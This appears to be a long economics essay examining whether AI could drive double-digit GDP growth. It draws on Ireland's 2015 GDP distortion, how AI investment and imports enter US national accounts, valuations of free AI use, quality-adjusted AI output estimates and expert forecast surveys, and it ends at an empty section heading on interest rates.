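Each new oil field raises the level of output once but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. The IMF projected that Guyana's economy would grow by about 10¼ percent in 2025, and its non-oil economy by 13 percent, according to the Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *IMF commends Guyana's massive economic transformation*. Since the total was lower than the non-oil figure, the IMF must have expected oil output to grow by less than 10 percent.

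Equatorial Guinea's real GDP grew about 150 percent in 1997, according to the World Bank, after oil companies opened a large offshore field. The economy has shrunk in most years since 2012 as its oil fields have run down.

Both economies are tiny. Guyana produces about 0.02 percent of world output, and foreign companies supplied the technology, equipment and customers. A small country that hosted very large AI data centres could grow in the same way, but we would learn little from it about growth in the countries that built the chips.

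### Ireland's 26 percent

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) raised its estimate of 2015 real GDP growth from 7.8 to 26.3 percent, according to *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (MerrionStreet, 2016). *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (CSO, 2016) called an increase of this size "unprecedented in OECD economies historically". Employment rose only 2.3 percent over the year.

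The cause was a decision by a few multinational companies to move intangible assets, mostly intellectual property, to their Irish units. Khder, Montornès and Ragache (2020), in *Irish GDP Growth in 2015*, trace how this raised GDP:

1. The companies moved assets worth about €300 billion onto Irish balance sheets. The move itself added nothing to GDP.
2. An Irish unit that now owned a product's design hired a factory abroad to make it. The goods went straight from the factory to customers in other countries and never entered Ireland.
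3. Under international accounting rules, the goods belonged to the Irish unit until their sale. Statisticians therefore recorded the sale as an Irish export and the factory's fee as an Irish import.
4. The profit in between counted as value added in Ireland.

Ireland already had some manufacturing of this kind, but it had added much less to GDP. The CSO's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Irish units used to pay foreign affiliates to use the intellectual property, and these payments largely cancelled out the exports. If a phone sells for €500, the materials and assembly cost €200, and the Irish unit pays a €280 royalty, Irish value added is €20. If the Irish unit owns the design, it pays no royalty and Irish value added is €300, even though the number of phones made is the same.

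Exports of goods that foreign factories processed or made for Irish units rose by €60 billion in 2015. Tax was a large part of Ireland's appeal. Khder and colleagues explain that companies could deduct the cost of intangible assets, even those bought from their own affiliates, from their Irish taxable income, and that this could reduce the effective tax rate on the resulting income to zero.

Gross national product (GNP) normally excludes the profits of foreign-owned companies, but it also rose by 16 percent. The relocated assets lose value each year, and this depreciation is subtracted from the profits attributed to foreign owners. GNP does not subtract depreciation, so that amount stayed in the Irish total.

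In 2017 the CSO therefore introduced modified gross national income (GNI*), which removes the effects of the most mobile assets and companies from gross national income (GNI). GNI is nearly the same as GNP. The table uses the CSO's first published figures, in billions of euros at current prices.

| | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | +35% |
| GNI, after net income paid abroad | 165.9 | 207.2 | +25% |
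| *Less* profits of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | 6.9 | 4.7 | |
| *Less* depreciation of relocated intellectual property | 0.8 | 25.0 | |
| *Less* depreciation of leased aircraft | 3.8 | 4.6 | |
| GNI* | 154.5 | 172.9 | +12% |

GNI* better reflects the size of the economy, but its real growth rate in 2015 is doubtful. The CSO's *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices* shows GNI* rising 9.4 percent at current prices in 2015 and falling 0.4 percent in real terms. This implies inflation of almost 10 percent in a year when Irish consumer prices hardly changed. Employment rose that year, so real growth was probably positive.

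Economists disagree about whether the GDP figure was wrong. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) argues that control over the assets seems to have moved to Ireland, and that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought them. It calls a consistent worldwide correction impossible, because statisticians would have to invent prices for transactions inside companies. Khder and colleagues want new rules that assign income from intellectual property to countries on economic grounds. Either way, 26 percent is a poor measure of how much more people in Ireland produced.

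The distortion continued after 2015. Irish GDP grew 10.1 percent in 2017 and 16.6 percent in 2021, according to CSO (2026). CSO first estimated 2025 growth at 12.3 percent, then cut the figure to 8.0 percent in July 2026, so a forecast of double-digit growth would have been judged correct in March and wrong in July. Real GNI* grew 4.7 percent in 2025, and CSO's *GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 driven by multinational-dominated sectors* (2026) puts GNI* at €334 billion, compared with GDP of €602 billion. GDP then fell 7.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 as an export surge reversed, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economy contracts by 7.1% in first quarter as export surge unwinds* (2026).

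### How AI profits could do the same

An AI model is at least as easy to move between countries as a phone design. A company can assign ownership of it to a subsidiary by contract, run it in data centres in several countries and sell access worldwide. The campaign group FACT Coalition, in *Ireland, AI and Microsoft's Vanishing Tax Bill*, expects AI profits to be especially easy to shift for this reason.

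Suppose an AI company earns $60 billion a year from its models and moves their ownership from the United States to a country with a GDP of $600 billion. That country's GDP could rise by 10 percent in one year. US GDP would fall by about 0.2 percent, and world output would not change.

Some of the companies that sell AI already book large profits in Ireland. Microsoft booked more than 80 percent of its $62.5 billion international profit there in its 2026 financial year, according to Setser and Weilandt in *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland*. Alphabet and Nvidia keep their intellectual property in the United States. OpenAI has sold directly to users in the European Union through an Irish subsidiary since February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. Selling through Ireland would raise Irish GDP only modestly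 if the subsidiary paid most of its revenue to an American owner of the models.

About half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, say it is unclear how this translates into the revenues and profits that companies' US units report, or how those figures are affected by prices charged between units of the same company.

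In the United States, the distortion has been too small to create double-digit growth. US GDP would be 1.5 percent higher if it included all the foreign profits of American multinationals, according to The Irish Times' *US multinationals do no just distort our GDP* (2023). Bringing all of them home at once would therefore add 1.5 points to growth for one year. The effect could become much larger if AI profits grew. If they reached a fifth of US GDP, moving a quarter of them abroad would cut measured output by 5 percent. Comparing GDP with employment and household consumption, as in Ireland, would help expose such a shift.

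### The very long run

Growth certainly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution. In 1870, American income per person was roughly six times bare subsistence. If it had grown 2 percent a year over the preceding century, it would have been at bare subsistence around 1780, and earlier generations could not have survived.

Some researchers see this as part of a longer acceleration. In 1993 Michael Kremer found that, for most of history, world population grew faster the larger it became. He used population as a stand-in for technology and output, since income per person stayed close to subsistence. The economist Robin Hanson instead describes a series of phases of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In his estimates, output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of about sixtyfold would make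 output double every three months.

David Roodman fitted a smooth curve called a power law to historical gross world product (GWP). Davidson reports that if the curve is extended, GWP would become infinite by 2047. On such a curve, the growth rate doubles each time the number of years left until that date halves. There were 80 years left in 1967 and 40 in 2007, so the growth rate should have doubled between those years. Instead it fell, from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent now. This fits Davidson's account, in which falling birth rates broke the feedback loop.

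The early data are also largely reconstructions, since nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE or even in 1700. Researchers multiply rough population estimates by an assumed income per person. Hanson's data came from the economist Bradford DeLong, who inferred early incomes partly from how fast population was growing. A curve fitted to such data therefore partly reflects the assumptions used to construct them.

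The argument that growth rose tenfold before and could do so again also depends on these estimates. If growth before the Industrial Revolution was 0.1 percent a year instead of 0.3, the rise to 3 percent was thirtyfold. Growth has risen by about three percentage points in all of history, and explosive growth would require another 27.

Growth also accelerated gradually in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began. Britain was the frontier economy of the period, and its output growth took about a century to rise from under 1 percent a year to a little over 2 percent.

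## AI in today's national accounts

A few years of GDP data would not have revealed Britain's Industrial Revolution, and US data on AI are also inconclusive so far. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) cites official data showing that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts growth in the two quarters in between at 2.5 and 2.2 percent, so output was about 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier.

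US labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. It was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The first estimates were 3.6 percent for the quarter (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026) and 2.1 percent over the year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous 12 years and 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to its long-run average, and the faster growth began three years before the release of ChatGPT.

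### Where AI spending goes

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other items include goods made abroad. Most of the examples in the table come from a January 2026 study by Carpinelli and colleagues, which traces AI through the US accounts.

| Item in GDP | Example |
|---|---|
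| Investment in structures | A cloud company builds a data centre |
| Investment in equipment | It fills the data centre with AI servers |
| Investment in intellectual property | OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's computers |
| Consumption | Someone pays for a ChatGPT subscription |
| Government spending | The Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud |
| Exports | A foreign firm uses a Google data centre in the United States |
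| Imports (subtracted) | The AI servers come from a factory in Mexico |
| No direct entry | A car maker pays for AI to run its production line |

The car maker's purchase has no entry of its own because it is an intermediate input, a good or service that a firm uses up in making something else. Its cost is already included in the price of the car.

### One imported chip

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy. The rack itself accounts for about two thirds of this, and the building, power supply and cooling account for the rest. Per chip, that is about $42,000 for the rack and $21,000 for everything else. Suppose that the rack is entirely imported and everything else is produced in the United States.

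1. When the company installs the chip, investment rises by $63,000 and imports by $42,000. GDP rises by $21,000.
2. The chip then earns rent. At published prices, a chip in constant use brings in between $92,000 and $140,000 a year. If the service goes to a household, a government or a foreign customer, GDP is higher by about that amount.
3. If a car maker rents the chip instead, value added rises in the data centre and falls by the same amount at the car maker. GDP rises only if the car maker produces more or better cars, or if the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.
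4. When the chip wears out, its replacement counts as new investment, with no deduction for the old chip.

At published prices, a chip can add several times as much to GDP in a year of use as it did on installation, although large customers probably pay less. Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales from new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has. They assume that a large share of these sales goes to final users, but acknowledge that they know of no data on the split between them and firms. If firms buy most of the computing, its effect on GDP will depend on what they do with it.

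Nvidia designs such chips in the United States and has them made abroad. Its American profits should count towards US GDP as exports of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official data may not include all of them.

### One free chatbot session

Suppose someone uses a free chatbot for an hour to complete a tax return that an accountant would have prepared for $200. The session has no price, so it adds nothing to consumption. If the chatbot company rents 10 cents' worth of computing for the session, the cloud provider's value added rises by 10 cents and the chatbot company's falls by 10 cents.

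The user's own work on the tax return is unpaid household production, which GDP excludes with or without AI. Consumption falls by the accountant's $200 fee, though the user will probably spend the money on something else. Once the accountant finds other work, people have both the tax return and whatever the accountant now produces, but GDP may be no higher than before.

### How much AI added in 2025 and 2026

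Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to nearly nothing. According to Gizmodo, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year, while Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution to growth over the whole year at "basically zero". The estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports.

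In the first three quarters of 2025, investment in computers rose at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent, and imports of computers rose at rates of 236, 47 and 24 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment as a whole contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter, or about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters.

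These figures cover only investment. Carpinelli and colleagues also calculate technology's contribution using value added in computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services, which includes sales to customers. By this measure, technology contributed 0.5 and 0.7 points in the first two quarters, but most of what these industries sell is not AI.

Two later estimates, each for a single quarter, also separate investment from imports.

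| Estimate | Quarter | AI investment before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Securities | Fourth of 2025 | +0.7 points | −0.6 points |
| Federal Reserve Board staff | First of 2026 | About +1.2 points | +0.73 points |

The Federal Reserve figures come from Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen, quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), and the TD Securities figures come from TMGM's *US GDP*. Timing probably explains the negative number. Buying an imported server leaves GDP unchanged, because the subtracted import is offset by an entry elsewhere in the accounts. Chips that arrive in December and spend a month in a warehouse, for example, count as inventories. An analyst who subtracts the imports without adding the inventories will find that AI lowered growth. Averages over several quarters are more reliable. Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited in Fortune (2026),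 attributes 0.3 points of the average 2.5 percent growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors.

Imports are still large. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. In the revised data, reported in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), imports of all kinds subtracted about 2.6 points from growth, and net exports as a whole subtracted 3.2. GDP grew 4.3 percent, so spending within the United States contributed 7.5 points. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment equaled half of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

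Subtracting imports corrects the accounting but does not measure how much growth AI caused. Rainey notes that data centres have crowded out home building, so growth without the AI boom might have been closer to the actual rate than these estimates suggest. On the other hand, AI has raised share prices, and richer shareholders spend more.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes AI hardware as equipment that becomes much cheaper and more powerful with each generation, so firms benefit only if they keep buying. That keeps investment high but does not by itself make it rise. Apollo Global Management expected the largest cloud companies to invest $646 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. If half of such spending goes on imports, it would have to rise by 16 percent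 of GDP in one year to add 8 points to growth. Double-digit growth would therefore have to come mainly from the use of AI.

### AI inside other industries

Most of AI's promised benefits would come from firms using it, but official statistics have the least detail on that use. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that business surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, but not which services it buys or how much it spends. Statisticians group AI purchases with other software. Some AI comes inside products that firms already use, such as Microsoft 365, and some is free.

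Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the Industrial Revolution. If statisticians had recorded what industries bought from one another then, the tables would have shown more steam engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. To see that, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

Output can count toward GDP even if it is hard to attribute to AI. If AI helps a drug company produce twice as much medicine, GDP includes the extra medicine even if no table lists AI's contribution. GDP is more likely to miss gains in services whose output statisticians cannot measure well. For example, they value most government services at cost, so if a public school uses AI to teach better, its measured output may not rise.

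Creative work is also hard to value. Statisticians count a film or a song as an investment if its owner will earn money from it for years, and they often value it at what it cost to make. Coyle and Poquiz note that AI can now make such works for almost nothing. Valuing them at cost would put their value near zero. Market prices are no easier to apply, because nobody has defined a unit for measuring the quantity of creative work such as songs.

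The 2025 international standard for national accounts will help a little by making AI a separate type of software and treating data as an asset. Countries will value data at the cost of producing it, plus a mark-up for firms that sell in the market. Coyle and Poquiz object that the value of data also depends on how good the AI trained on it turns out to be.

### Free use and GDP-B

Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI as of August 2025. Few of them paid for it. Coyle and Poquiz cite estimates that ChatGPT had 15.5 million paying subscribers worldwide in 2025 and 400 million weekly users, which would put the paying share at about 4 percent.

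Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their co-authors have proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds the benefits that people get from free goods to ordinary GDP. They estimate these benefits by finding the smallest payment for which people would give a good up. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) describes two of their experiments:

- **Facebook.** Each participant chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000, with at least 200 people at each. They carried out the choice of one participant in 200 and checked online that those who had agreed to leave did so.
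- **Smartphone cameras.** Students in the Netherlands named the lowest payment they would accept to lose their phone's cameras for a month. One in 50 entered a lottery that drew a random price. If the price was above a student's bid, the researchers covered the cameras with a signed seal that broke if anyone peeled it off.

Participants had a reason to answer honestly because they might really lose the good. An early version of the GDP-B paper estimated that including Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

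Collis and Brynjolfsson found in late 2024 that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Multiplying this by 82 million users and 12 months gives a benefit of about $97 billion a year, or 0.33 percent of GDP. If all of this benefit arose in the two years after ChatGPT's release, it added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

The blog post's objection to GDP-B is that it adjusts GDP for the benefits of only a few chosen goods. Every good is worth more to some buyers than its price, and this extra benefit can shrink as well as grow. If a chatbot replaces a search engine that people also valued, counting the gain and ignoring the loss overstates growth. Comparing the added benefits with GDP is also uneven, because GDP values everything else at its price. The value of tap water would be enormous if statisticians measured it by what people would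 need to be paid to do without it.

### Quality-adjusted AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure AI output directly. Korinek also led the work on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Their method has four steps:

1. They use electricity projections and the characteristics of AI chips to estimate how much computing US data centres do.
2. They value it at the rental price of the chips. This gives $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
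3. They assume that half the computing goes to running AI for users and half to training and research.
4. They adjust each half for quality. For use, they follow the cheapest price at which a model of a given benchmark performance is available. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year.

Because the method starts from computing rather than sales, it includes free use. By this measure, quality-adjusted AI production grew about 2,300 percent, a 24-fold increase, in both 2024 and 2025. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter policy brief by Korinek and McKelvey, identifies better algorithms as the largest cause of this growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips.

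The growth rate depends heavily on the unit. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a fixed level of benchmark performance falls about 97 percent a year. But models use 2.2 times as many tokens to answer a benchmark question as they did the year before, so the price per answer falls only 94 percent a year. The table applies each unit to the computing used to serve users in 2025.

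| Unit of AI output | Output in 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dollars of computing | 2.4 times |
| Physical computing power | 3.1 times |
| Benchmark answers of fixed quality | About 39 times |
| Tokens of fixed quality | About 85 times |

A count of useful tasks would be better than any of these, but Korinek and McKelvey have no such data. They accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple jobs, such as checking an email's spelling, where last year's model would be just as useful.

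Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" as if all AI activity took place on an island. The island sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. In 2025 its services were worth $164 billion and its investment in models $110 billion. Subtracting $23 billion of imported inputs leaves an AI GDP of about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. AI GDP grew about 2,660 percent in real terms that year.

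They estimate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if the quality improvements had passed fully into final output. These figures are an upper bound, and they do not conclude that US GDP is badly wrong today.

Even these upper bounds look too high. A single annual Fisher link gives figures close to these bounds, but it overstates growth when one price collapses, so the Törnqvist formula is a better guide here. AI GDP averaged about 0.6 percent of US GDP across 2024 and 2025, and the price implied by its nominal and real growth fell by a factor of 11, or 2.4 in natural logarithms. Multiplying the GDP share by the log price decline gives a correction of about 1.4 percentage points for 2025. The same method gives 0.6 points for 2024.

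### How much growth could be missing

US GDP is about $31 trillion, so raising annual growth by 8 percentage points, from 2 to 10 percent, would add about $2.5 trillion of output in the first year.

| Possible gap in measured US growth | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Value of generative AI to consumers, 2023–24 | Less than 0.2 |
| Quality-adjusted AI in 2025, by the Törnqvist formula | 1.4 |
| Quality-adjusted AI in 2025, Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound | 4 |
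| A shift from 2 to 10 percent growth | 8 |

The United States is very unlikely to have had unnoticed double-digit growth in 2025. Adding the largest correction to the measured 2.1 percent gives about 6 percent, and adding both corrections would count free use twice. Free AI could supply the missing 8 points only if its value to consumers rose in one year by about 25 times the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated. American adults would have to value it, on average, at roughly $770 a month more than the year before.

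A gap of 8 percentage points between true and published growth would also be hard to miss for long, because after ten years true output would be more than twice the published figure. Korinek and McKelvey note that earlier researchers looked for growth from the internet that the statistics had missed, and found that it was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

They think AI could eventually be different because it can replace human labour, whereas the value of earlier digital technology was limited by its users' time and attention. The size of the possible error depends on AI's share of spending. If quality-adjusted prices kept falling 11-fold a year and official price indices showed no fall, official statistics would miss 8 points of growth once that share reached 3.3 percent. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP was 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025 and more than doubled in dollars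 that year. At that pace, its share would pass 3.3 percent in 2027.

The error would be that large only if benchmark gains were worth as much to final buyers as the falling prices imply, which is doubtful even now. Korinek and McKelvey also expect AI prices to fall more slowly, or even rise, once AI competes directly with human workers. AI's growth would then appear in GDP through ordinary sales, perhaps suddenly.

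## Expert surveys and interest rates

Surveys and bond prices indicate how many people expect growth to jump soon, even though statistics on past output cannot show whether it will.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The median economist expects US GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s.

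Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls. But the team invited 4,866 experts and only 147 finished, and it later excluded some of those. Of the economists, 42 percent had fewer than 1,000 citations and only two came from the pool of well-known economists, though the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "leading". They were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent.

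### What the GDP question asked

Karger and colleagues asked for "the annualized change, in percent, in the real Gross Domestic Product (GDP)" for the United States "between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030", and the same for 2045 to 2050. The answers are therefore average annual growth rates over five-year periods, not forecasts for 2030 or 2050 alone.

A five-year average can hide a late acceleration. If growth were 2.5 percent for four years and 15 percent in the fifth, the average would be 4.9 percent. Even someone who expected the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would have forecast a single-digit average, because growth in that scenario averages about 7.6 percent over the five years.

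The survey also has no growth question for the 15 years between the two periods, so a low forecast for the late 2040s does not rule out double-digit growth before then. Suppose output rose fivefold between 2030 and 2045, which is 11.3 percent a year, and growth then fell to 3.5 percent. A forecast of 3.5 percent for 2045 to 2050 would be correct even after 15 years of double-digit growth. In explaining a forecast, one economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if the fast phase of adoption had ended by 2045.

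### The forecasts

Respondents gave one overall forecast and one for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher as quickly as most people.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

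Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, compared with 47 percent for moderate and 39 percent for slow. AI experts gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 16 percent, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

The table gives each group's median growth forecasts, with the chance of growth above 10 percent in the last column.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | Chance of growth above 10%, 2045–49, rapid |
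|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.4% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–29 is close to recent growth but higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Those eight are all between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

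Karger and colleagues calculated the chances in the last column by fitting a bell curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves. The figures are therefore average probabilities, not the share of people who forecast growth above 10 percent. The economists' average probability of growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s is 0.9 percent when the rapid scenario is not assumed.

The medians don't show how much individual forecasts varied. In the rapid scenario, about a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent growth or more for the late 2040s. A quarter of economists gave a central forecast of 4.5 percent or more, but about a quarter thought there was at least a one in ten chance of growth reaching 10 percent in that scenario.

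The survey's design may have pulled forecasts towards historical values. The form displayed charts of past data, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on them too much. They also invited experts to review any of their own forecasts that looked inconsistent or unusual, including any GDP growth rate above 30 percent. Experts were free to keep their answers, and the medians barely changed. Weighting had the largest effect on economists' medians, lowering their forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

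### Did respondents assume full automation?

The rapid scenario describes AI that is capable of close to full automation. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay their use. A capability counts if an AI system has it, works as reliably as a human professional and needs computing that costs no more than that professional's 2025 salary. This test excludes the price of a robot's body. People still set the overall direction of work in this scenario.

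Economists' other forecasts for 2050 in this scenario describe an economy in which people still do much of the work:

- 55 percent of adults are in the labour force, down from 62.6 percent in 2025.
- Unemployment is 6 percent.
- Workers receive 45 percent of income in the nonfarm business sector, down from 55 percent.
- People use generative AI in 62 percent of their working hours.

In the AK model of full automation, where machines multiply without workers, labour's share of income would be close to zero. Economists who expected faster growth also expected AI to replace more people. About a quarter of the economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent a year for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 47 percent, compared with 58 percent among the others.

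The 3.5 percent figure therefore does not contradict models that predict explosive growth under full automation, because it does not estimate growth in that case. It does conflict with the idea that very capable AI would soon lead to full automation. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Those economies did not have machines that could do most of their work.

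The economists' median forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, they expect TFP to grow 2.5 percent a year. If capital grew as fast as output and labour's share were 45 percent, this would raise output by 2.5 / 0.45 = 5.6 percent a year with a constant workforce, but they forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent. Part of the gap arises because the TFP question covers only private business, and the medians come from different people. But the comparison suggests that many respondents did not work out how a rising capital share would affect growth.

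### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that people with different growth forecasts mostly disagree about how capable AI will become: the "disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). As evidence, he points out in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively assume that AI will not improve, whereas Epoch AI's GATE model has full automation in 2034.

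The low forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. Cunningham's list includes estimates for Europe from researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, and both estimates use Acemoglu's formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, like Acemoglu, assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. If that figure is too low, several forecasts are too low for the same reason.

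Karger and colleagues test the claim directly by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. Imagine picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's range of possibilities. The results vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation among economists | Share, 2025–29 | Share, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
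| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, and their disagreement about growth within a given scenario is more than 50 times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

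Their result depends heavily on how little growth the economists expect from rapid AI progress. The last row of the table is proportional to

(variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress) × (extra growth expected from rapid progress)²

On average, the economists expect rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to growth in 2025–29. With an effect that small, raising the probability of rapid progress from 7 to 20 percent barely changes a GDP forecast. If the economists expected rapid progress to add about 7 points, and nothing else changed, disagreement about the pace of AI would matter as much to the forecast as disagreement about its effects.

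In an example in the paper's appendix, the method gives the opposite answer. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens and 2 percent otherwise. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth if it happens and 2.4 percent otherwise. Disagreement about the pace of AI then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3 percent.

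The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress by then may expect very different AI in 2050. One respondent expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit on capability in 2030, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have imagined different levels. They also cap growth at 10 percent when calculating the variance, so a forecast of 30 percent counts the same as one of 10 percent, which removes much of the disagreement that matters most for explosive growth.

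Other evidence supports their conclusion for economists in general. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts, answered a shorter version of the survey. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet the median overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was again 2.5 percent. Cunningham may still be right about the published forecasts, because they were based on very different assumptions about AI. Economists who discuss the same scenario still disagree about its effect on growth.

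### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults for the Anthropic Institute and obtained a higher implied growth rate by a less direct method. They asked:

1. when AI will be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty
2. how widely people will use AI
3. how much it will raise productivity
4. whether it will replace workers or help them
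5. how long displaced workers will take to find a new job

They then put the median answers into their economic model. The result was close to the model's "substantial" scenario, in which AI makes GDP about 8 percent higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4 percent lower.

If GDP would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, a gain of 8 percent by 2030 implies average growth of about 3.6 percent over 2025–29. Members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4 percent for that period overall, and 3.5 percent even in the rapid scenario. The two surveys used different samples at different times, but the gap suggests that the way researchers ask the question matters. People may expect large effects at work without concluding that GDP will grow faster.

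The 8 percent figure is calculated from respondents' answers, and few of them may believe it. The model multiplies several inputs together, so the median answers need not produce the median respondent's GDP forecast. It also relies on assumptions that respondents were not asked about, such as how much capital firms can add. Korinek and colleagues note that views varied widely, so a minority of respondents could hold beliefs that would produce far more growth in the same model. Neither the median answers nor the scenario they resemble leads to double-digit growth by 2030.

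### Interest rates and expected growth

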